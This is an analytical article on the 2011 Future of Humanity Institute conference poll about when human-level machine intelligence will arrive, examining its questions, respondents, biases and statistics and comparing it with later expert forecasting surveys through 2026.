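# The 2011 Future of Humanity Institute survey on when human-level machine intelligence will arrive

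## How the poll was done and who answered

The 2011 Future of Humanity Institute survey was a short poll about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran it at a conference in Oxford on 16 January 2011, and 35 people took part. Its best-known result is the median estimate of 2050 for when a machine able to do virtually all human cognitive work would have a 50% chance of existing. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) presents the results in twelve pages, with a copy of the form at the end. The poll is one of 20 in *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), an inventory maintained by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies AI forecasts.

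### The institute and its conference

The Future of Humanity Institute was a small research group at Oxford University where philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists studied large questions about humanity's future. Bostrom, a philosopher, founded it in 2005. It closed on 16 April 2024, after the university's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising and then declined to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg (2024), who was a researcher there, tells this history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. In 2008 he and Bostrom wrote a roadmap for whole brain emulation, the idea of making a detailed computer copy of a particular brain's workings.

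The institute conducted the poll while it was turning towards AI. Its early work had dealt largely with the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, those that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Sandberg, the January 2011 meeting was the institute's first conference explicitly about AI, and an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated among attendees.

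According to its notice, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011* ran from 14 to 17 January at St Catherine's College and Jesus College. The notice describes a long weekend for experts and students "bridging philosophy, cognitive science, and machine intelligence", with questions that ranged from what holds our experiences together to how to create effective collective or artificial intelligence. Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind spoke. Bryce Huebner talked about collective intelligence, and Jürgen Schmidhuber about what theoretical computer science might reveal about creativity and consciousness. Moshe Looks of Google described how very large data sets might produce a statistical kind of intelligence. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, discussed the foresight needed to make AI safe.

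### The questionnaire

Attendees received the form on the third day. Sandberg and Bostrom headed it "Informal poll on machine intelligence", promised anonymity and said that they would publish the compiled statistics. It had eight questions:

1. By what year would human-level machine intelligence have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having arrived, assuming that no global catastrophe halts progress? ("Never" was an acceptable answer.)
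2. What type of organisation is most likely to develop it first? (A probability each for industry, academia, military or government, a small independent group or individual, an open source project, and "other".)
3. How good or bad are the ultimate consequences likely to be? (A probability for each of five grades, from extremely good to extremely bad or existential catastrophe.)
4. Is there a milestone that, once reached, would make you expect such a machine within five years? (Free text.)
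5. How similar will the first such machine be to the human brain? (One answer to circle: whole brain emulation, substantially inspired by biology, or completely artificial.)
6. What field do you mainly work in?
7. How much had you thought about these issues before the conference? (Five steps, from "not at all" to "major research focus".)
8. How probable is it that Watson, an IBM computer, will win at the television quiz *Jeopardy* in February?

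Because of the condition in the first question, the answers are forecasts for a world in which research carries on, rather than forecasts of what will happen all things considered. A respondent who thought a nuclear war quite likely before 2050 had to set that possibility aside, and so could give an earlier year than they would have without the condition.

Above the first question, the form defined a human-level machine intelligence as one that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including tasks that require "scientific creativity, common sense, or social skills". This is a fairly demanding standard for such an informal poll, though it is clearer for some hard cases than for others.

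A system that makes major scientific discoveries but cannot negotiate, comfort or teach does not meet the definition, because social skills are one of the three abilities it names. The word "virtually" allows some gaps, but it would be odd to excuse a failure in one of those three. The definition doesn't specify how many other tasks a machine may fail, so respondents might have disagreed about whether a machine that could do 95% of cognitive jobs would qualify.

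The 2011 definition has no condition on price, which makes it unclear whether a machine that can do every cognitive task but costs far more than a person would count. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) asks this about a system that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year, and distinguishes between human-level at any cost and human-level at human cost, which people often confuse. On the most natural reading of the 2011 wording, the expensive machine qualifies, since it *can* substitute for people even if no employer would pay for it. But "substitute" also has an economic sense, and a respondent thinking of the labour market might have given a later year to allow for the price to fall. The Expert Surveys on Progress in AI of 2016 and 2022 removed this ambiguity by asking about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish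 every task better and more cheaply than human workers". That definition is also stricter because "every task" includes physical work, which the 2011 definition does not require.

The phrase "human-level" is a little misleading. Skills develop at different rates, so by the time a machine acquires the last human ability, it will already be far better than people at many others. AI Impacts' *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* uses arithmetic as the example. The definition therefore sets a minimum that even the machine's weakest skills must meet. Respondents who pictured a machine with roughly human ability at everything had a less capable machine in mind than the definition describes, which may have led some of them to give earlier dates.

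The poll defined "human-level", though readers who know it only from secondary summaries may not realise this. AI Impacts offers what it calls a full list of the exact descriptions of human-level AI in the various surveys, but its entry for 2011 contains only the wording of the date question, which suggests that respondents had to decide for themselves what the term meant. The omission is understandable, because Sandberg and Bostrom repeat the questions in the body of their report but give the definition only in the copy of the form at the back.

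### The people who answered

Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms and put the response rate at about 41%, which implies they asked roughly 85 people. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The rest, 13 at most, came from business and from academic disciplines that included neuroscience, physics, psychology, literature and sustainable development. Fewer than a quarter of the respondents named AI or robotics as their field, so it is hard to call the result a forecast by AI experts.

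They had nonetheless thought about the subject. Their mean score on the five-step scale of prior engagement was 3.75, a little below the fourth step, "minor research focus / sustained study". AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* (2014) describes the respondents as roughly evenly divided among the top three steps. An exactly even division would give a mean of 4, so the true distribution leaned somewhat lower. The scale records how much thought people said they had given the subject and doesn't measure their skill at forecasting it.

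Sandberg and Bostrom tested whether specialists answered differently from other respondents. They sorted the respondents into four groups (philosophy; AI and robotics; general computer science and software engineering; general academia and business) and ran an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between group averages with the spread of answers inside the groups. They found no statistically significant differences between the groups on who would develop the machine, what the outcome would be, what type of AI it would be, how much they had previously thought about the subject, or Watson's chances. They also found none after merging the four groups into two, technical and non-technical. They concluded that participants' views "did not link strongly to their formal background".

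With groups this small, such a test can reliably detect only very large differences. If the two merged groups had 16 and 19 members, and their true averages differed by half a standard deviation, which most social scientists would call a moderate gap, a conventional test would detect it only about three times in ten. For a four-in-five chance of detection, the gap would need to be about one standard deviation, or more than one and a half for eight AI researchers against six philosophers. In the poll, the median philosopher gave Watson a 50% chance and the median member of the general academic group gave it 70%, and even this gap was not statistically significant.

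The list of tests also leaves out the three date answers, which are the ones most readers care about. Sandberg, posting on his blog as Anders3 (2011), wrote more broadly in *When will we get our robot overlords?* that there were "no real group differences" among philosophers, AI people and other academics, but neither he nor the report gives dates by field. It is therefore unknown whether the AI researchers in the room expected human-level machine intelligence sooner than the philosophers did.

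### Selection effects and other sources of error

Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey "merely an informal polling of an already self-selected group" and advised readers to take it "with a large grain of salt". They said its reliability was limited by the small number of responses, visiting groups whose members presumably held correlated views, the simple design, and the limits of the questionnaire. On the blog, Anders3 added that the study "doesn't prove anything in particular".

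Self-selection is probably the most serious source of bias. People who think that machine intelligence is far off, or a confused idea, have little reason to spend a long weekend at a conference about it, so those who attend will tend to expect it sooner. They may also be more likely to expect it to matter a great deal, for good or ill, which would bias their answers about consequences as well as dates. A larger sample from the same conference would not have helped, because the bias comes from who chose to attend.

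How large the bias might be depends on what kind of conference this was, and AI Impacts describes it in terms that fit a different event, held almost two years later. It calls the conference an "AGI impacts conference" and groups the poll with surveys taken at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad human-like ability. In December 2012 the institute hosted AGI-12, the fifth annual conference on artificial general intelligence, and immediately afterwards a meeting called AGI-Impacts, which PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* announced as the first conference on its subject. Logic List's *AGI-12 / AGI-Impact* advertised the pair as the 2012 Winter Intelligence Conference. The conference where the poll was taken was also called the Winter Intelligence Conference, which probably caused the confusion.

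Whether respondents count as AGI researchers matters for judging how biased their predictions might be. AI Impacts argues that AGI conferences attract many people who are trying to build human-level AI, and that such people may be too optimistic, both because optimists are the ones who take up the project and because people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* puts the gap between the predictions of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers at roughly two decades. It treats this as a rough upper limit on the bias, but cautions that greater expertise could also explain the difference. At most eight of the 35 respondents at the January 2011 conference could have been AGI researchers in this sense, and the number was probably lower, since most work in AI and robotics at the time had narrower aims. The two-decade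 figure therefore cannot simply be applied to this survey. Still, the people who came, including the philosophers and physicists, were unlikely to be typical of their fields in their interest in the topic. If a shared interest in machine intelligence brought everyone to Oxford, that alone could explain why their views differed so little by discipline.

A second round of selection took place at the conference, where about 50 of the people asked did not return a form. AI Impacts treats the 41% response rate as limiting the resulting bias, which seems generous. With 59% missing, a 20-year gap between the average answers of respondents and non-respondents would put the survey's average about 12 years (59% of 20) away from the average for everyone asked. Nobody knows whether there was such a gap, or in which direction, because Sandberg and Bostrom published no comparison of the two groups. Sceptics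 may have declined to name a year for something they thought ill-defined, or busy specialists may have skipped the form.

The visiting groups reduced the number of independent opinions in an already small sample. Colleagues who travel together have often read the same papers and reached similar conclusions through discussion, so their forms carry less information than the same number of forms from strangers. Statisticians express this as a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation between its members' answers. For example, if all 35 respondents had come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 3 and the poll would be worth about 12 independent opinions. The actual effect can't be calculated because the report does not identify the groups or count their forms. Such correlation doesn't necessarily make the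 median earlier or later, but it makes the median less stable, since one more or one fewer group could move it. The conference was also a shared influence. By the third day everyone could have heard the same talks, including one by an author of the poll, and some had presumably read his manuscript. Anonymity relieved respondents of pressure to please him, but his arguments could still have influenced their answers.

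The questionnaire gave respondents probabilities and asked for the year matching each one. No second version gave years and asked for probabilities, so the survey cannot detect a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording of a question. The question about resemblance to the brain asked respondents to circle one option, so it did not record how confident they were. Someone who leaned 40% towards a completely artificial design, and 30% towards each of the others, counted the same as someone who was certain.

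## The answers on dates and consequences

The date question produced three lists of years, one for each level of probability. Sandberg and Bostrom summarised each list with five numbers:

| Chance that the machine exists | Earliest answer | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Latest answer (besides "never") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
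| 90% | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the quartiles are the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way along. Half of the answers for the 50% year were therefore between 2040 and 2080.

The first quartile of the 10% year is 2020, but AI Impacts gives it as 2015, which was the earliest answer. The wrong figure would mean that about a quarter of the respondents saw a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence within four years of the conference. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online chronology of forecasts, cites AI Impacts and repeats the error, putting the 10% chance at "around 2015-2030".

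### What the dates mean

The figure of 2050 is the median of the years by which respondents thought human-level machine intelligence was 50% likely to arrive. Their answers differed by decades, with a quarter giving 2040 or earlier and a quarter giving 2080 or later.

The three medians do not necessarily describe any one person's view. Suppose three people answered 2028, 2040 and 2200; 2020, 2050 and 2100; and 2035, 2080 and 2150. The medians would be 2028, 2050 and 2150, exactly as in the poll, though nobody gave that combination. Treating a curve through the three medians as the group's forecast could therefore be misleading, because the curve mixes answers from different people.

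Later surveys dealt with this by treating each person's answers as a unit. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) fitted a smooth probability curve to each respondent's three answers. A shape and a scale define each curve, and the group's forecast was the curve with the median of each. The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI instead averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Both methods require the individual responses, so the published summary of the 2011 poll is not enough to apply either.

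Sandberg and Bostrom printed a cumulative chart of the 50% years, which is easy to misread as a group forecast. For each year, it shows the share of respondents whose 50% year was that year or earlier. If everyone had answered 2040, the chart would show 100% from 2040 onwards, even though every respondent saw an even chance that human-level machine intelligence would not exist by then.

Nobody gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving before 2030, 19 years after the survey, or a 90% chance of arriving before 2050. But half of those who gave a year for a 10% chance chose 2028 or earlier, which was within about 17 years of the survey.

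The answers are also less precise than they look, because respondents typically rounded to the decade. Sandberg and Bostrom smoothed their chart to allow for this. When answers cluster on round years, the median tends to either stay the same or jump by ten years. A median of 2050 is therefore better read as "around the middle of the century" than as meaningfully different from 2047 or 2053.

### The long tail

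The answers are strongly skewed towards later dates. The earliest 50% year was 20 years before the median, and the latest was a thousand years after it. The medians show the same skew, with 22 years between the 10% and 50% years and 100 years between the 50% and 90% years.

The median is more informative than the mean here because a single extreme answer can shift the mean by decades. If one of 30 answers changed from 2080 to 3050, the mean would rise by about 32 years, but the median would not move, because it depends only on how many answers lie on each side. For the 90% year, changing one answer from 2250 to 10,000 would add about 258 years to the mean. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no means for the dates, and they left two extreme outliers, presumably 3050 and 10,000, off their box plot.

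Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a later and larger poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as a machine that matches or beats a typical person at most human professions. The median 50% year was 2040, and the mean was 41 years later, in 2081. They explain that the median was always lower than the mean because respondents could not forecast an arrival in the past but could enter any year up to 5000, so outliers could occur only on the late side.

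The respondent who answered 10,000 may not have meant it as a date. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences and let them write any number of years. They treated every answer above 5,000 years as "never", and some respondents confirmed in comments that they had meant this. The 2011 answer of 10,000 was almost 8,000 years away, so it would also count as "never" under that rule. The answer of 3050 would still count as a date, though it could also be a mistake for 2050.

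### The people who answered "never"

Five of the 35 respondents doubted that human-level machine intelligence was certain to arrive eventually. Two implied that it was impossible. Three implied a chance of between 50% and 90% that it would ever arrive, presumably by giving years for 10% and 50% and writing "never" for 90%.

A median can include answers of "never", since they rank after every year, but a mean can't, since it needs a number for each answer. Leaving these answers out makes the group look more confident than it was that human-level machine intelligence would arrive.

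The 90% year shows the effect most clearly. If 30 people gave a year, the median is halfway between the 15th and 16th answers. Adding five answers of "never" at the late end brings the total to 35 and makes the 18th answer the median. That is two and a half places later, somewhere between 2150 and 2250, or about 2183 if the answers in that range were evenly spaced. The third quartile moves further, from the 23rd answer to the 27th, which falls between 2250 and the last year on the list, 10,000.

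The change to the 50% year is smaller. Only two people had no 50% year, because the other three doubters thought human-level machine intelligence was more likely than not to arrive eventually. The median of the 33 years is the 17th, and adding the two answers of "never" makes it the 18th. Given the rounding, the 17th and 18th answers may well be the same year. The 90% year is more sensitive because more people lacked one and because its answers are further apart, so moving one place in the order changes the median by more years.

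Sandberg and Bostrom's wording leaves it unclear which answers they counted, and so whether any such correction is needed. After describing the five doubters, they introduce the date figures as those of "the remaining responses". Taken literally, this means that all three rows of the table rest on 30 people and omit the 10% and 50% years that three of the doubters gave. Putting all five doubters back would then place the median 50% year somewhere between the 15th and the 18th of the 30 answers, depending on whether those three gave early or late years. But Sandberg and Bostrom also label the latest answers "maximum (besides 'Never')", which would be odd if they had already removed every "never". They may have kept all 35 answers in order and excluded "never" only when reporting the maximum, in which case the medians need no correction.

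The median 10% year, 2028, is weak evidence that the list had 30 answers rather than 33 or 35. Most people rounded their answers, so 2028 is an unusual median. It could be the midpoint of 2025 and 2030, which is 2027.5, rounded up. A median can fall between two answers only when the number of answers is even. However, someone may simply have written 2028.

Müller and Bostrom avoided the problem by giving respondents a separate box for "never" and publishing the counts. Of 170 people, two ticked it for the 10% year, seven for the 50% year and 28 for the 90% year. They also left these answers out of their averages, but readers can use the counts to add them back. In their survey, 16% gave no 90% year, close to the 14% (five of 35) in the 2011 poll. Fitting curves does not solve the problem, because the type of curve Zhang and colleagues used assumes, as they point out, that the probability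 eventually reaches 100%.

### "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress"

Respondents had to set catastrophe aside when answering the date question, which affects how to read all of these answers, including "never". The five doubters must have had some other reason, such as a belief that the task is impossible or that people would never carry it through.

The condition also matters for those who gave dates, because people in these circles took catastrophe seriously. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) polled participants at a July 2008 Oxford conference on such risks, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. The conference presumably attracted people who worried about extinction more than most, and part of the risk they had in mind was superintelligent AI, which could hardly cause extinction before machine intelligence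 arrived. Still, an audience with even roughly similar views would have given noticeably different answers without the condition.

Someone might give human-level machine intelligence a 90% chance of arriving by 2150 if nothing halts progress, but also see a 15% chance that a catastrophe will halt progress before then. Their overall estimate for 2150 could be as low as 76.5% (85% of 90%), or somewhat higher if the machine might arrive before the catastrophe. Without the condition that nothing halts progress, they might not give a 90% chance by any year, however sure they were that the technology was feasible.

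### Good and bad consequences

The third question asked how positive or negative the ultimate consequences of creating human-level "(and beyond human-level)" machine intelligence were likely to be. Respondents divided their probability among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and "extremely bad/existential catastrophe".

The worst grade is hard to interpret because the slash in its label could mean that "extremely bad" and "existential catastrophe" are the same thing, or that the grade covers both. Respondents might have counted a permanent tyranny under this grade, or a disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest to recover. The probability assigned to it is therefore not an estimate of the chance of human extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom shorten the label to "extremely bad" in the body of their report, so existential catastrophe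 is mentioned only in the copy of the form.

On average, respondents gave more probability to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes than to the grades between them. This could reflect strong disagreement between optimists and pessimists, or a shared view that the stakes are very high and the outcome is uncertain. If five people give 80% to an extremely good outcome and 0% to an extremely bad one, and five others do the reverse, the average is 40% for each extreme. The average is the same if all ten people give 40% to each extreme.

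Sandberg and Bostrom could see from the individual forms that many respondents gave strong weight to both extremes at once, so the pattern did not come from two opposed camps. This is probably the question's most interesting result, and a summary such as "opinion was balanced" would hide it. Someone who gives 40% to each extreme has an average view in the middle of the scale but thinks a more or less neutral outcome is unlikely.

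In their discussion, Sandberg and Bostrom describe "great disagreement and uncertainty" about the consequences and a very broad spread in estimates of the risk to humanity. One participant noted that extremely good and extremely bad consequences might coexist, with great benefits that require extraordinary control. The form had no place for that view because its five grades were alternatives.

### Correlations between answers

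Sandberg and Bostrom also tested whether answers to one question went together with answers to another. They report three correlations, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 a perfect one:

- 0.8 between the 10% year and the probability of neutral consequences, so that people with later dates expected less dramatic effects;
- 0.64 between the probability that an open source project would build the machine first and the probability of an extremely good outcome;
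- 0.66 between the probability of some "other" developer and the probability of neutral consequences.

These three correlations remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. At the usual 5% level, about six in 120 tests will appear "significant" by luck alone. *Etymologia* (2015) explains that the correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 120 tests, a correlation counts only if chance would produce one that strong less than about 0.04% of the time.

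The figure of 120 appears to be a slip. Sandberg and Bostrom state that they had 17 variables, and the form does contain 17 items that can be expressed as numbers. But 17 variables make 136 pairs (17 × 16 / 2), and 120 is the number for 16 variables. The difference hardly matters here, because with 35 respondents a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.56 to pass the test with 120 pairs and 0.57 with 136, and all three exceed both. Many real but moderate relations would fall below this threshold. Critics of the Bonferroni correction consider it too conservative for this reason, especially when there are many tests.

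A more serious worry is that one or two people could have produced these correlations. Three quarters of the 10% years were 2030 or earlier, but one was 2080. Suppose that 34 people give dates averaging 2028, with a standard deviation of seven years, and probabilities of a neutral outcome averaging 10%, with a standard deviation of ten points, and that the two are unrelated. Adding one person who answers 2080 and 80% raises the ordinary correlation from zero to about 0.6. One or two people could also have produced the other two correlations, because most respondents gave open source projects and "other" developers little probability. The suggestions under "other" ranged from the finance industry to bacteria in the environment, so it is hard to see what common belief would link them to a neutral outcome.

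A scatterplot would show whether a few forms produced the correlation, and *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* advises reviewers to look closely at correlations reported without one. The link between late dates and neutral consequences is easy to explain, since someone who expects slow progress may also expect society to have time to adapt. But with so few respondents, it is better treated as a hypothesis to test in a larger survey than as a finding.

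## How the results compare with other expert surveys

The median 50% year in the 2011 poll was 39 years away. In eight other polls held between 2009 and 2026, it was anywhere from 7 to 45 years away:

| Year | Who answered | Answers | What they forecast | 10%, 50% and 90% years | Years from survey to 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Attendees of AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence | 21 | A machine passes the Turing test | 2020, 2040, 2075 | 31 |
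| 2011 | Attendees of the Oxford conference | 35 | A machine can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028, 2050, 2150 | 39 |
| 2011–12 | Researchers interviewed by Alexander Kruel | 37 | AI is roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025, 2035, 2070 | 23–24 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's four groups | 170 | A machine can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2022, 2040, 2075 | 27–28 |
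| 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 352 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2025, 2061, – | 45 |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 461 | As in 2016 | 2029, 2060, 2288 | 38 |
| 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 1,714 | As in 2016 | 2027, 2047, 2186 | 24 |
| February 2026 | Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | 59 | AI can fully automate over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | –, 2033, – | 7 |
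| April–May 2026 | Experts on the LEAP forecasting panel | – | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | –, 2050 (conditional), – | 24 |

AI Impacts lists most of the figures up to 2023. Bruce Klein's 2007 poll does not fit the table because he asked for a date without a probability. The median of its 888 answers was between 2030 and 2050, and Sandberg and Bostrom describe the poll as dominated by AI optimists.

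The 90% years are not all comparable. The 2011 figure is a median. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues instead fitted a curve to each person's answers to the 2022 and 2023 surveys, then averaged the curves. Suppose 60 of 100 people are sure the machine will arrive by 2050 and the other 40 are sure it will arrive after 2150. The median 90% year is then 2050 or earlier, but the averaged curve does not reach 90% until after 2150.

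The 2050 date in the last row assumes that experts will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It comes from LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly polls AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that more than half the panel would agree on this before 2100. If that happens, the median forecasts are a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Someone who held exactly these views would see only a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065, so their unconditional 50% year would be in the late 2050s. However, the panel might take some years to agree that AGI had arrived, in which case AGI itself would come earlier than these dates.

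### What later surveys took from the 2011 form

Müller and Bostrom tried to word their questions so that the answers would be comparable with those from earlier polls. Their date question closely follows the 2011 one, and Sandberg helped with the wording.

The 2011 form ruled out a global catastrophe that halts progress, while Müller and Bostrom told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Only the newer wording excludes a long war that slows research without stopping it, so it should produce slightly earlier dates, other things being equal.

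They also dropped the phrase "human-level", which they considered elusive and likely to provoke resistance. They wanted a new term that would not associate the survey with any particular camp, and chose "high-level machine intelligence". The two terms have the same initials, so readers can easily assume the two surveys used the same definition.

Müller and Bostrom left out the 2011 questions about who would build the machine, what milestone would precede it and whether Watson would win. They opened instead with a list of research approaches, partly to make respondents think about what the machine would require before naming a year. The 2011 survey had barely covered machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. Müller and Bostrom asked how soon these would follow high-level machine intelligence, and the median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within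 30 years.

Kruel borrowed more directly from the 2011 form. His interview questions, as quoted by AI Impacts, repeat its phrases "no global catastrophe halts progress" and "by what year would you assign a 10%/50%/90% chance". The AI Impacts surveys drew more on Müller and Bostrom, including their condition about scientific activity and their questions about what would happen two and 30 years after human-level machine intelligence arrived.

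### Differences of definition

The 2011 definition, "virtually all cognitive tasks", is in one way more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions". It requires scientific creativity, whereas a machine without it would still meet Müller and Bostrom's definition if it could do 60% of professions. But professions include physical work, so a machine that could do every desk job but no physical work would meet the 2011 definition and might not meet theirs, if most professions require physical work.

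Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that they should perhaps have specified what they meant by "most" professions. It could mean most of the entries on a list of professions, or the professions in which most people work. A machine might be able to do the work of many specialised professions but not the jobs of most drivers, cleaners and shop workers.

The AI Impacts surveys have the strictest definition in the table because it covers "every task". The Summit definition also covers physical work and requires machines to be better and cheaper than people, but it allows them to fail at almost 10% of roles. Several Summit respondents said they gave later dates because of physical jobs, and one put the difference at between one and three years.

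LEAP's definition is closer in scope to the 2011 one because it leaves out physical work. It requires AGI to outperform an employee at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The 2011 definition set no skill level or cost limit. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary instead describes AGI as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so people who quote the 2050 figure may attach the wrong definition to it.

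These definitions leave respondents a lot to interpret. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, gave an example of a more precise version of Müller and Bostrom's definition. In this version, a machine must match the median paid worker in 95% of listed occupations, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost. Changing any of these numbers could change the date. He warned that respondents to existing surveys might have been forecasting "radically different things".

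The same 21 people forecast several milestones in the AGI-09 survey, which gives some idea of how much the choice of milestone matters. Their median 50% year was 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for the Turing test (passing for human in conversation) and 2045 for Nobel-quality research. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that their respondents were "somewhat more pessimistic" than those at AGI-09. At the 50% level, the gap is ten years for the Turing test but five for Nobel-quality research, which is arguably the better match because the 2011 definition includes scientific creativity. A five-year difference is negligible with samples this small and answers rounded to the decade.

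### Framing effects

In the 2023 survey, the forecast for machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2047. For every *occupation*, it was 2116. This 69-year gap is larger than the range of 50% years in the table, although the two questions seem to describe almost the same event. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast for occupations was also much later than the one for tasks in 2016 (2136 and 2061) and in 2022 (2164 and 2060).

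Grace and colleagues do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations produced different forecasts. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. Before the question about all occupations, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them consider obstacles that they did not consider when asked about "every task".

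The 2011 question is more like the one that produced the earlier date. It refers to tasks and sets catastrophe aside, and no questions about particular jobs come before it. The 2011 respondents might well have given later years if they had first had to imagine a machine replacing a therapist or a head teacher. (Their definition did mention social skills, but a reader can pass over two words quickly.)

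A second framing effect comes from whether a survey asks for years or probabilities. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents probabilities and asked for years, as Sandberg and Bostrom had done. They gave the other half years and asked for probabilities. In 2023 the first group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, and the second group gave it a 50% chance within 34. The published figure of 2047 combines the two, so the 2011 median is better compared with the first group's figure, which is about 2040.

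Both effects suggest that many respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind, though neither effect shows which answer is right. A ten-year difference between two surveys with different wording is therefore weak evidence that their respondents disagreed.

### Who answered

Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups, which makes their survey the best guide to how much the choice of respondents matters. The groups were:

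- participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki (43 answers, a 49% response rate);
- participants in the AGI conferences held in Oxford in December 2012 (72 answers, 65%);
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (26 answers, 10%);
- the 100 most cited living authors in AI (29 answers, 29%).

The AGI participants gave a median year of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The Thessaloniki group gave 2048, and the Greek association and the most cited authors both gave 2050. The AGI participants supplied 72 of the 170 answers, so they strongly influenced the overall median, which was also 2040. Without them, it would have been between 2048 and 2050, because the median of a merged group always lies between the medians of its parts.

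This is probably the most informative comparison for the 2011 poll. The questions were similar and asked only about two years apart, and three different groups gave almost the same 50% year as the 2011 respondents. So mid-century was not an eccentric estimate at the time, even if the 2011 respondents were an unusual group. Muehlhauser regards the poll of highly cited authors as the only survey of its period whose respondents were mostly AI scientists, were not mainly enthusiasts for human-level AI, and were selected by an objective criterion. Their agreement with the 2011 median therefore counts for more than agreement from the AGI-09 attendees would.

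AI Impacts' list obscures this agreement because it gives the wrong medians for the most cited authors. It lists 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the figures for all four groups combined. The correct medians are 2024, 2050 and 2070.

However, the results differ for the 90% year, which was 2150 in the 2011 survey and between 2065 and 2093 in Müller and Bostrom's groups. The definitions may explain part of this gap. If a few human abilities prove very hard to reproduce, machines could handle "most professions" long before they could handle "virtually all cognitive tasks". Someone unsure about those abilities would need a much later year to be 90% confident under the 2011 survey's definition, which required the latter.

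Müller and Bostrom also tried to find out what non-respondents thought. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and prominent critic of AI who had spoken at the Thessaloniki conference, told them that even formulating such a questionnaire was "biased and is a waste of time". They then pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents from the Thessaloniki and most-cited groups to answer, and three did. The two from the most-cited group gave earlier years for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence than their group's median, and the Thessaloniki participant gave a later year than that group's median. Three answers are too few to show whether sceptics were avoiding the survey, especially since the most determined sceptics would have refused the second request as well.

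Other surveys also show large differences between groups. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of 123 voters said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said this would take more than 50 years. In the 2011 poll, only two of 35 people implied that human-level machine intelligence was impossible. "Every aspect" sets a high bar, but the wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Müller and Bostrom wrote that the 2011 group overlapped significantly with the one at AGI-09. They gave no count, but at most eight of the 2011 respondents worked in AI or robotics, so if the overlap was large, most of it must have come from other fields.

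The 2026 Summit poll is the clearest case of a selected sample. Its respondents were leaders and thinkers working on AI safety and existential risk, and none gave a 50% year later than 2045, five years before the 2011 median. Critics objected that the organisers had largely invited people from one school of thought about AI risk. One added that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. The person who reported the results accepted that the group was selected, which is to be expected at an event about existential risk, but doubted that the reading circulated beforehand had influenced the answers much, since many attendees probably responded before reading it.

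That defence is reasonable, but the dispute about the reading was mostly over which risks deserve more money and attention. The defence does not affect the objection about dates, which depends on who was invited. The poll is good evidence of what this community believed in February 2026, but not of what AI experts in general believed.

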